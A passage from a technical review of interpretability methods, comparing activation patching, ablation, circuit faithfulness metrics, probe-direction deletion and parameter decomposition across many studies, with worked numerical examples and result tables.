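| Second component | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Readout | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Readout with one component patched from the other prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Readout with one component removed | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Readout with both removed | −0.6 | −0.6 |

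Each component looks sufficient, because patching it from A into B flips the answer, but also unnecessary, because removing it alone flips the answer on neither A nor B. Removing both flips the answer on A, but neither is a backup for the other, because the losses on A from removing each one add (1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6). Khemais proves that such examples exist for any number of components from two upwards.

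The two methods agree on the size of the effect if researchers score removal by how much it narrows the gap between the prompts. Removing one component narrows the gap from 4.0 to 2.0, and patching it moves the readout by the same 2.0. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, extend this to real networks. Let F be the summed contrast of a set of heads, counting only what they add directly to the readout. If everything else that happens in the network shifts each measurement by at most ε, then

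|narrowing of the gap by removal − F| ≤ ε

|patching effect − F| ≤ ε

The two scores therefore differ by at most 2ε. The theorem does not say that ε is small, which depends on the network.

Li and colleagues tested the relationship in Pythia-410M with prompts containing long runs of the symbols B and C. They measured how changing the number of each symbol shifted the model's preference between the words "various" and "successful". Across 500 sets of heads for each of four symbol orders, F correlated with the removal effect at 0.841 to 0.923 and with the patching effects at 0.755 to 0.884. They point out that a high correlation does not limit ε. They also intervened only at the last position of the prompt, where a head can affect the answer directly, so agreement could be worse for heads that work at earlier positions.

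### The collapse theorem

With both components removed, the readout is −0.6 on both prompts, so the model no longer distinguishes them. Khemais's collapse theorem states when this happens. For a removed set of components, define three quantities:

- s̄ is the average of the two original readouts.
- q̄ is the average of the set's total contributions on the two prompts.
- Ψ is the part of the gap between the prompts that comes from everything outside the set.

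After the removal,

readout on A = s̄ − q̄ + Ψ/2

readout on B = s̄ − q̄ − Ψ/2

Both readouts equal s̄ if and only if q̄ and Ψ are both zero. In the example, Ψ is zero because everything outside the set contributes the same amount on both prompts. The set contributes 3.6 on A and −0.4 on B, so q̄ is 1.6. The shared value is therefore 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, not the average readout of 1.0.

The replacement value determines the shared value, and therefore which prompt the model gets wrong. Zeroing both components makes the model fail on A. If mean ablation instead fixes each contribution at its average over the two prompts, 0.8, the readout is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 on both, and the model fails on B. A researcher who tested only prompts like B would find the components unnecessary under zero ablation and necessary under mean ablation, although both interventions erase the same distinction between the prompts.

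Exact zeros almost never occur in trained networks, so Khemais also proves a version with tolerances. If |s̄| is larger than |q̄| + |Ψ|/2, both readouts have the sign of s̄, and the model gets exactly one of the two prompts wrong. Zeroing both components in the example does not meet this condition, and both readouts end up with the opposite sign.

### The correction for normalisation

In the simplified model, removing a component leaves every other contribution unchanged. In a typical transformer layer, however, the MLP block reads the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it, so removing a head changes what the MLP block computes.

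Let r be the stream after the heads have written to it, η the part of a head's output that the researcher removes, and g the combined function of normalisation and the MLP block. The additive prediction then misses a change in the MLP block's output:

g(r − η) − g(r) = −Dg(r)η − R, with ‖R‖ ≤ Λ‖η‖²

Dg(r) is the matrix of slopes of g at r, and Λ bounds the curvature of g. If the layer feeds the readout directly, the prediction error is exactly this change's effect on the readout. The error is zero when only the MLP block is removed, because the block's input stays the same.

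Only R is second order, although Khemais at one point calls the whole interaction second order. The first term is proportional to η, so for small removals, halving the removed output only halves the error.

A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), covers removals that span several layers. It splits the error into one term for each layer and a remainder for interaction between layers. For two layers, the remainder is a difference between four runs, like the interaction in a noising score. In small transformers, the remainder had a median size of 0.59 logits, compared with 0.31 for the sum of the single-layer terms and 0.30 for the total error. The single-layer terms and the remainder often partly cancelled, so a limit on the single-layer terms would not be enough to determine how large the total error is.

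### Tests on trained networks

Khemais tested the theory on small four-layer transformers that looked up a value in a list of three key-value pairs. A marker showed whether the next token was the key itself (format A) or a disguised key that the network had to decode first (format B). Khemais removed selected directions from the weights, which for a single component gives the same result as removing those directions from its activation.

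In one network, patching the first MLP block flipped 85% of answers, with a median recovery score of 1.043. After the weights feeding that site were removed, the network still got 57% of answers right in the format that had received the patches. Patching the block was therefore sufficient to change most answers, but the block was necessary for fewer than half.

In another network, removing more reversed which prompts failed. Removing part of one attention head made the network decode undisguised keys on 93% of the format A prompts tested, while it still answered 96.3% of format B prompts correctly. When Khemais also removed part of the same layer's MLP block, the network used disguised keys without decoding them on 97.7% of format B prompts, but answered 99.7% of format A prompts correctly. Someone who tested only format A would conclude that the larger removal was harmless. The collapse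 theorem's conditions cannot hold for both removals, and the measurements show that they failed for the larger one, where |q̄| was 6.3 and |s̄| only 4.2.

The version with tolerances rarely provided a guarantee. Its condition held in 10.0% of 4,680 tests, although both readouts had the predicted sign in 44.5%.

Khemais also looked for a cut-off that shows when to trust the additive model. In the first 14 removals, the model predicted the edited network's answers well whenever its largest error in the readout was below 6.78 logits, and poorly whenever that error was above 9.95. No removal fell between the two values. Khemais then applied this rule, unchanged, to 39 removals, 25 of them new. Nine broke the rule, and seven fell in the previously empty range.

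The size of the error and the share of correctly predicted answers still had a rank correlation of −0.83. This is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because both quantities compare essentially the same prediction with the same edited network.

The companion paper provides a harder test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model that nobody trained for the purpose. For each of five pairs of IOI prompts, Khemais searched for up to six heads and MLP blocks that together restored the answer when patched, then zeroed the same components on both prompts. If contributions simply add, a set that restores a fraction R of the gap should leave a fraction 1 − R when removed. The published results allow a direct comparison:

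| Names in the prompts | Share of gap restored by patching | Share that should remain after removal | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.245 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.037 | 0.224 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.761 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.396 |

For Anna and Mike, patching restored the whole gap, but removing the same components left about three quarters of it. The difference between contrast and level cannot explain this, because the level cancels when one prompt's readout is subtracted from the other's. The components must have interacted with each other or with the rest of the network. The table has only one pair of prompts for each set of names, which is too few to tell how common such large failures are.

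### Interactions that single-site patching cannot detect

Patching one component at a time can miss an interaction between components, no matter how many replacement values a researcher tries. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains this by examining which internal states an experiment reaches.

Suppose an upstream component has activation a and a downstream one has activation b, with both equal to 0 on the clean prompt. Left alone, the downstream component computes b = a. Here are two possible rules for the readout:

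- a + b
- a + b + 5a(b − a)

Patching the upstream component to 1 makes b equal 1 as well, and both rules give 2. Patching the downstream component to 1 leaves a at 0, and both rules give 1. The extra term is zero in every such experiment. A researcher has to control both components to tell the rules apart. With a = 1 and b = 0, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives −4.

Kadu and colleagues count how much single-site patching leaves undetermined if the readout is a polynomial of degree at most 3. With k components, such a polynomial has (k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)/6 coefficients. When each connection is a straight-line function, patching one component moves the network along a line, where the polynomial becomes a cubic in one variable, with four coefficients. All k lines pass through the clean state and share its constant term, so the experiments determine 1 + 3k independent quantities.

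| Components | Coefficients | Determined by single-site patching | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30.0%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 (62.9%) |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 (71.4%) |

These percentages count possible interactions and do not measure how strong those interactions are in a trained network. They also depend on using straight-line connections. In the idealised cases that Kadu and colleagues analyse, a connection through normalisation hides only terms of degree 5 or more, and one through a softmax or a gate hides no polynomial terms.

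They then examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In all 185, single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic interaction, because the downstream activations did not lie exactly on a line. But the evidence it gave was often weak. In 171 runs, the interaction that the connection would hide had a mean square more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single-site patching. In 180 runs, this ratio was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions.

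Such comparisons are fair only if both methods use the same range of replacement values. In an earlier version, only the single-site patches used values outside the range of activations on real prompts. Joint patching then seemed to give weaker evidence about at least one interaction in 105 runs, but in only 9 once the ranges matched.

### Testing whether an effect carries over

The 185 runs show which interactions an experiment could detect, not whether they exist. Kadu and colleagues tested for one directly in the IOI circuit, asking whether a name mover's effect stays the same after an S-inhibition head changes. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head's output is u and the name mover's output is v, with 0 standing for the clean output. The transport contrast is

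T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the name mover's output after the S-inhibition head has changed, and the second is the same effect before the change. If T is zero, the effect is the same before and after the change. Single-site patching generally provides only the two runs in the second bracket, because a name mover recomputes its output when an upstream head changes.

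Kadu and colleagues paired four S-inhibition heads with the three name movers and tested 256 combinations of outputs for each pair and prompt. In the median case, the root mean square of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. T was larger for some combinations, reaching 17.4% of the typical effect in the median case.

A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small T in all eight sentence templates. It could not establish whether T was larger than for unrelated heads, because most of their values were too close to numerical error. A cubic model fitted to single-site data was a poor substitute for the extra runs, predicting T with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

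This result is consistent with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for S-inhibition heads, because the transport test fixes the name mover's output and so blocks the main route by which S-inhibition heads act. The small T shows that the logit difference combines the two heads' outputs almost additively. It does not measure how much an S-inhibition head changes a name mover's output.

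### A disagreement between layers in TabPFN

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found that removing and patching a head can have their largest effects in different layers. They studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts the label of a new table row from labelled rows. On a task with the target a × b + c, they tested the three heads in each layer that combine information across columns. Removing head 2 had the largest effect in layer 0 (0.076 standard deviations), while patching it from a clean table into a corrupted one had the largest effect in layer 6 (0.228). For heads 0 and 1, both methods had their largest effects in the same layers.

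Heads that share a number in different layers have separate weights, so the comparison involves two components, although the paper treats them as one head that is most necessary in one layer and most restorable in another. The head in layer 0 may contribute much the same on clean and corrupted tables, which would give it a high level and a low contrast. The head in layer 6 may have a low level and a high contrast. Measuring how much each removal narrows the gap between the clean and corrupted predictions would test this explanation.

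The peaks also differed on a second task, whose target was the square of the sum of 50 features. Removing head 2 had the largest effect in layer 16, while patching it had the largest effect in layer 13, where the clean activation moved the prediction further from the clean result. Two synthetic tasks are too few to show how often the methods disagree in this model.

### Conditions for agreement

Whether patching and removal should agree depends on what a researcher compares:

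- If contributions add, removal on prompt A has the same effect as noising whenever the replacement value contributes as much as the component does on prompt B. Zero ablation meets this condition when the component contributes nothing on B.
- If contributions add, mean ablation over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt has on average half the effect of patching, so the two methods rank components in the same order.
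- For any constant replacement value, the narrowing of the gap matches the patching effect as long as the rest of the network responds little to either intervention. The error has to be small compared with the effects themselves, or the ranking may still change.
- Equal changes in the readout need not flip the same answers. Patching one component changes the readout by 2.0 in both directions in the example, but flips only B, where the margin is 1.0 instead of 3.0.
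- An effect measured in the intact model predicts the result of a joint intervention only if it stays the same after the other components change. Testing this takes the four runs of the transport contrast, with outputs in the range where the researcher wants to use the prediction.

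## Testing whether a whole circuit or subspace is necessary

A circuit that can produce a behaviour on its own may still be hardly necessary for that behaviour in the full model. Researchers therefore measure how much the behaviour weakens when they remove the whole circuit, as well as how much of the behaviour remains when they remove everything else.

### Removing the circuit or keeping only the circuit

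Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put both tests on the same scale. Let Y be the average logit difference in the intact model and Y_all its value after every candidate component takes its activation from a counterfactual prompt. Y_without is the value after replacing only the circuit, and Y_only is the value after replacing only the components outside it. Then

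faithfulness = (Y_only − Y_all) / (Y − Y_all)

kill = (Y − Y_without) / (Y − Y_all)

Faithfulness measures what the circuit can do alone, and "kill" measures how necessary it is. In place of kill, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness", which measures how much of the behavior remains after the circuit is removed and equals 1 − kill. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

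Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything replaced, 3 with only the circuit kept, and 3.2 with only the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then 0.75 and kill is 0.2, because the circuit can do most of the task but so can the rest of the model. If the circuit instead performed one of several steps that were all required, kill would be 1 and faithfulness would be 0.

Either score can fall below 0 or above 1. In the patching experiment where replacing the 26 IOI heads did more damage than replacing all 144 heads, the circuit's kill score was 1.29 and its faithfulness score was 0.61.

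Both tests let the remaining components respond to the removal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured removal effects while holding randomly chosen later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate. On IOI, when all remaining components could respond, removing the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14 and removing the backups had an effect of 0.74. With some later components held fixed, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60, respectively. The first pair of numbers measures what the model loses in practice, while the second is a better guide to which group the model normally relies on.

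### The removal method is part of the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recomputed this figure under other reasonable ablation choices. The figure rose when connections were removed instead of whole heads, in one version to a median well above 100%. It fell when resampling replaced mean ablation, and when components were removed at every token position instead of only outside the positions named in the circuit.

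The order of averaging also mattered, as it does for recovery scores. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave substantially higher figures than calculating one percentage from the average logit differences.

Some of these choices affect what is being measured, not only the score. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One attention head uses only position information from its connection to the input. Position information is the same on every prompt, so the connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which preserves that information, but necessary under zero ablation, which removes it. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic search methods missed part of the true circuit, but they had defined the true circuit by zero ablation while the methods used resampling. When the true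 circuit was also defined by resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Later work found that choosing to test heads or individual connections can greatly change a circuit's measured accuracy. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Researchers commonly test such circuits by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one selected connection. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections, so much of the apparent success came from connections outside the circuit.

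The 75 circuits came from prompts with rare, common or mixed tokens, and they differed in structure. Yet connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Finding a connection in a circuit that passes a faithfulness test is therefore weak evidence that the connection is necessary, since another search might have left it out.

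### Removing components in ranked order

Testing only one circuit size can hide how the damage builds up, so researchers often rank components and remove the top one, then the top two, and so on. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used this method to study models' preference between nouns for people and nouns for things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a thing. They compared the average logits of more than 400 nouns of each kind and ranked connections by EAP-IG in four models.

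Reaching 85% faithfulness required keeping 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. But removing only the top 20 connections cut faithfulness below 10% in all four. Both results would make sense if the connections work as a chain, so that removing a few links breaks the whole circuit.

Two checks support the result. Removing other sets of 20 connections did much less damage, and when Punzo and colleagues deleted the circuit and searched the damaged model for a replacement, they found no strong one. Searching the damaged model is a better test than searching the intact model, where an inactive backup can look irrelevant.

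Neither check shows that the 20 connections are specific to this task. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP block. If the model needs that block to process the verb at all, removing the connection would probably disrupt any task that depends on the verb. The circuits' accuracy also depended on the prompts. With sentences from another dataset and proper names as answers, the circuits were correct in 5% to 52% of cases, while the full models were correct in 84% to 94%.

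In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) define their circuit for subject-verb agreement as the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They measure necessity as the share of the model's preference for the correct verb form that mean-ablating the neurons removes. To measure sufficiency, they give the neurons their values from a sentence whose subject is singular instead of plural, or vice versa, and divide the resulting shift in preference by the shift from changing the whole sentence.

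In Pythia-1B, this set had 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps and 21 after 18,000, although the model had already learned agreement by step 2,000. Two attention heads carried the subject's number early in training, and a different head carried it later. A component can therefore stop being necessary while the behaviour stays almost the same, so a claim of necessity applies to one checkpoint of a model.

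Ranked removal depends on how accurate the ranking is, and scores for single components leave out interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore train the ranking on sets of heads. Their method draws a set, removes its heads together, and raises the chance of drawing heads whose sets did more damage. The sets shrink during training, which helps separate the important heads from the rest. Across five tasks and three models, the resulting circuits did better on kill than EAP-IG's, and at least as well as those found by exact removal of single heads.

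They also change how a ranking is scored. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards circuits that exceed the full model's performance and gives circuits with half of all components as much weight as circuits with 1%. They put circuit size on a logarithmic scale so that the score depends more on small circuits.

### Matched random controls

Removing any large set of components does some damage. It shrinks the residual stream, gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, and takes out general-purpose parts that every task uses. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

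necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, 65% with the random set removed and 20% with the circuit removed. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points, but removing the random set already lowers it by 25, so necessity is (65 − 20)/90 = 0.5.

Li and Subramani applied this to five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they identified the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit contained the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set those components to zero on 200 new examples.

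| Circuit | Average necessity |
|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, ranked by EAP-IG | 0.56 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, ranked by RelP | 0.11 |
| Neurons, ranked by EAP-IG | 0.49 |
| Neurons, ranked by RelP | 0.50 |

The first figure is hard to interpret because a matched control does not always exist. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so a random set drawn from outside the circuit cannot contain any. The test then compares ablating every MLP block with ablating some attention heads, which almost guarantees a high score. The RelP figure may be low because RelP leaves out MLP blocks that every task needs. The random sets would then often include those blocks, and ablating them would do as much damage as ablating the circuit.

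The layers from which random components are drawn also matter. In their study of long runs of symbols, Li and colleagues compared the selected heads with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. They then tested the heads on a different task, in which the model read sixteen reports such as "the item is open" and answered whether one state had more support than the other. Removing eight heads selected only on symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while removing the matched random sets lowered it by 0.8. The depth of the selected heads is therefore unlikely to explain the larger loss.

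A control can also reverse a conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Some researchers treat its attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then measured how well the model predicted which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene, with 0.5 being the score expected by chance.

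| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 20 "regulatory" heads | 0.703 |
| Top 50 "regulatory" heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Only removing random heads made a statistically significant difference to the gene-response score. Without that result, the flat results might have suggested that the score was insensitive to removing any heads. The interventions did take effect, since removing the top heads changed the model's own output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. The "regulatory" heads therefore matter more than random ones when measured by the model's output, but less when measured by the gene-response score.

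Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant computation is spread across the network. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The intact score of 0.704 is also the score the paper gives for predictions read from attention in layer 13. If the removal experiments also read predictions there, removing later components could not change the score, which would explain why zeroing the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 15 left it at exactly 0.704. The random heads could then have done more harm simply because more of them came from early layers. Removing random sets of heads matched by layer would test this.

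### Circuits that other tasks also need

Removing a circuit can lower a task's accuracy more than removing a random control does, either because that task in particular depends on the circuit or because every task does. To distinguish these cases, Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

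| Circuit | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP | Share of a typical example's circuit that lies in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |

For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but very few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

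Overlap between the circuits explains much of the first result. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing only the components that two circuits shared usually did more damage than removing those unique to one of them. The exception was addition, where the components unique to the addition circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% of accuracy on the other tasks.

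A gap near zero can also mean that the removals were too destructive. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy from 100% to zero, the gap is zero even if one circuit matters far more for the task. Testing smaller circuits or using soft ablation could reveal the difference.

The IOI results also show that a circuit built from components that examples share can miss the ones each example needs. Removing the neurons that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy unchanged. The same happened in Gemma-2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network learns in order to describe activations with few active units. Removing the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that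 the recurring features encode the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between examples.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine necessity and specificity in a "net" score. They cap the circuit's kill on its own task at 1, then subtract its average kill on the other tasks, counting negative values as zero. If a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others, its average kill on the others is 0.1 and its net score is 0.8. If negative values were not counted as zero, the improvement on the last task would offset some of the harm to the others.

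### Deleting a direction and deleting what it encodes

The same questions arise for directions. A researcher often finds one by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from a layer's activations. If the unit vector w is the probe's direction and h an activation, the usual test removes the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

To test whether a model needs a variable, a researcher can delete the direction a probe uses to read it. If the model then fails at the task, the researcher concludes that it needed the variable. If nothing changes, the researcher concludes that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that both conclusions assume the variable is gone. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from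 the second copy. Whether the model fails depends on which copy it uses.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five types, including transformers, on three tasks: finding whether a sequence has an odd number of ones (parity), the result of a series of permutations, and how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang then deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's.

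A large drop after ablating a single direction shows that the direction is necessary for the behaviour, so the title goes a little too far in calling single-direction ablation "not a necessity test". However, the ablation doesn't test whether the model needs the variable, because the variable is still there.

To remove the variable itself, Jiang used an existing method called iterative nullspace projection:

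1. Fit a probe to the activations at one layer.
2. Delete its direction and fit a new probe to what remains.
3. Repeat until no new probe beats chance, or until 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions are gone.
4. Delete all the collected directions while the network runs, and measure its accuracy.
5. Do the same with a random subspace of equal dimension.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over four networks each. A loss of 1 means that accuracy fell to chance.

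| Task | Network | Directions deleted | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

For parity and permutations, deleting one direction caused a loss of at most 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that the networks did not need the variable. Deleting the subspace caused losses of 78% to 98% in nine of the ten task-network combinations. An appendix gives larger single-direction losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the near-zero losses may depend on details of the test.

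The bracket results show why the control matters. The transformer lost 0.586 even when the 100 directions removed, out of 128, were chosen at random. Removing 32 directions gives a better comparison because the losses from the tested and random directions are far apart.

Random deletion is also a kind of soft ablation. Deleting k of d dimensions at random leaves a signal along any fixed direction with, on average, a fraction 1 − k/d of its strength, so deleting 100 of 128 leaves about 22%. That may be enough for parity, which has only two possible values, but not for bracket depth, which has eleven.

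After 23 deletions in one Mamba network, a new probe for parity scored 0.514 (chance is 0.5), but the network still did the task as well as before. This negative result means that the network either did not need parity at that layer or used information about it that a linear probe cannot detect.

The method is harder to apply to wider models. In versions of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M that Jiang had fine-tuned on these tasks, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 deletions. The losses on parity were still large, 0.713 and 0.886, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. On brackets, random deletion alone caused a loss of 0.418 in Pythia.

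The random subspaces also match the probes' subspaces only in dimension. In most of the networks, the first probe direction carried tens of times as much of the activations' variance as a random direction, so erasing a probe's subspace may remove much more of the activation. Jiang ran a variance-matched control for single directions, and deleting the control directions did almost no harm. The same control for whole subspaces would show how much of the loss comes from removing the variable and how much from the amount of activity deleted.

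## Partial ablation as a training criterion

The tests described so far start from components that a researcher has already chosen, such as heads, neurons or a probe's directions. In parameter decomposition, researchers use ablation to find the components. They write each weight matrix of a trained network as a sum of simple pieces, then adjust the pieces so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.

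### Splitting a weight matrix

Each piece is the product of two vectors, U and V, and the pieces add up to the original matrix W:

W ≈ U_1V_1ᵀ + U_2V_2ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

When the matrix acts on an activation x, piece c contributes (V_c · x)U_c, so V_c determines which input direction the piece responds to and U_c determines the direction of its output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, and a piece of an attention layer can span several heads.

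A matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in countless ways. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) choose among these splits based on which pieces the network can do without. An earlier method from the same line of work ranked pieces by gradient estimates and kept a fixed number per input, which made its results very sensitive to that number.

SPD gives each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. A piece is unimportant to the extent that a researcher can ablate it by any amount, alone or together with other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. If g is 0, the piece can have any strength from zero to full. If g is 0.95, it can lose up to 5% of its strength, and if g is 1, it must keep its full strength.

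Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original network on an input x, and predict g for every piece. In SPD, a very small network for each piece makes the prediction from V · x.
2. For each piece, draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and compute the mask m = g + (1 − g)r, which lies between g and 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, m is 0.6.
3. Multiply each piece by its mask, add the pieces up into new weight matrices, and run the network on x again.
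4. Penalise any difference between the new output and the original one.
5. Penalise importance itself, by adding up g^p over all pieces for some positive exponent p.
6. Penalise any difference between the original weights and the sum of the unmasked pieces.

Gradient descent on the total penalty adjusts both the pieces and the predictions. Without the fifth step, every g could stay at 1 and the output would never change.

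Multiplying a piece by m changes its contribution from (V · x)U to m(V · x)U. This is soft ablation with zero as the replacement value, applied to thousands of pieces at once.

### Two redundant pieces

An invented example shows what the partial masks add. Let a and b be the fractions kept of pieces A and B, and let the behaviour be

Y = a² + b(1 − a)²

A does all the work in the intact network, and B takes over as A weakens.

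| Kept of A | Kept of B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

As with backup heads, full removals show only that the network needs at least one of A and B. They give no reason to keep one rather than the other.

Partial removals determine how important the criterion judges A and B to be. If B stays whole and A's mask is random, Y averages 2/3, because the strength curve dips in the middle. If A stays whole, Y is 1 whatever happens to B. The criterion therefore gives A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0, even though the behaviour survives A's complete removal. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the usual counterfactual test, since in a network that repairs itself, a component can be causally important for an output that does not depend on it.

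Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces together is also too weak a test. If one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged. Deleting only one changes it, so both are important under the SPD criterion.

Some redundancy remains ambiguous even with partial masks. Suppose Y is min(1, a + b), so that either piece suffices. Every permitted combination of masks then preserves the behaviour as long as the two importances add up to at least 1, and the exponent p determines which way of dividing them has the lowest penalty. With p = 2, giving each piece an importance of 0.5 has a total penalty of 0.5, while giving one piece 1 and the other 0 has a penalty of 1. With p = 0.4, the penalties are 1.52 and 1, so training favours keeping one piece and labelling the other unimportant, but the network's behaviour doesn't determine which one it keeps.

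### Networks with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew. One network compresses 5 inputs into 2 dimensions and reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when its input is present, so the right pieces are the five columns. SPD could use up to 20 pieces but used five. Their directions matched the columns with a mean cosine similarity of 1.000, and their sizes averaged 0.993 of the columns' sizes, compared with about 0.9 under the earlier method.

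A harder network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. SPD split its input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, and its output matrix into 50 pieces that were active together and so behaved as a single unit. The earlier method had split the output matrix into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues believe SPD's split is correct, but they were unsure beforehand what the correct split was, so this part of the experiment is weaker evidence. Versions of the network with two or three layers gave similar results, although these depended on the random starting values.

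Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers. They let the predicted importance depend on other positions in the text, since the same word can matter in one place and not in another. They also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf, which gave 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other.

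With so few examples, training can turn unused pieces into new computation that the original model never performs. To counter this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random subset of layers at a time, so that the pieces had to work with the other layers' original weights.

### Searching for the worst mask

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's definition of importance but chooses masks in three ways:

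- It draws random values between g and 1, as SPD does.
- It applies masks to a random subset of the weight matrices and leaves the others intact.
- It uses gradient ascent to find the permitted masks that change the output most.

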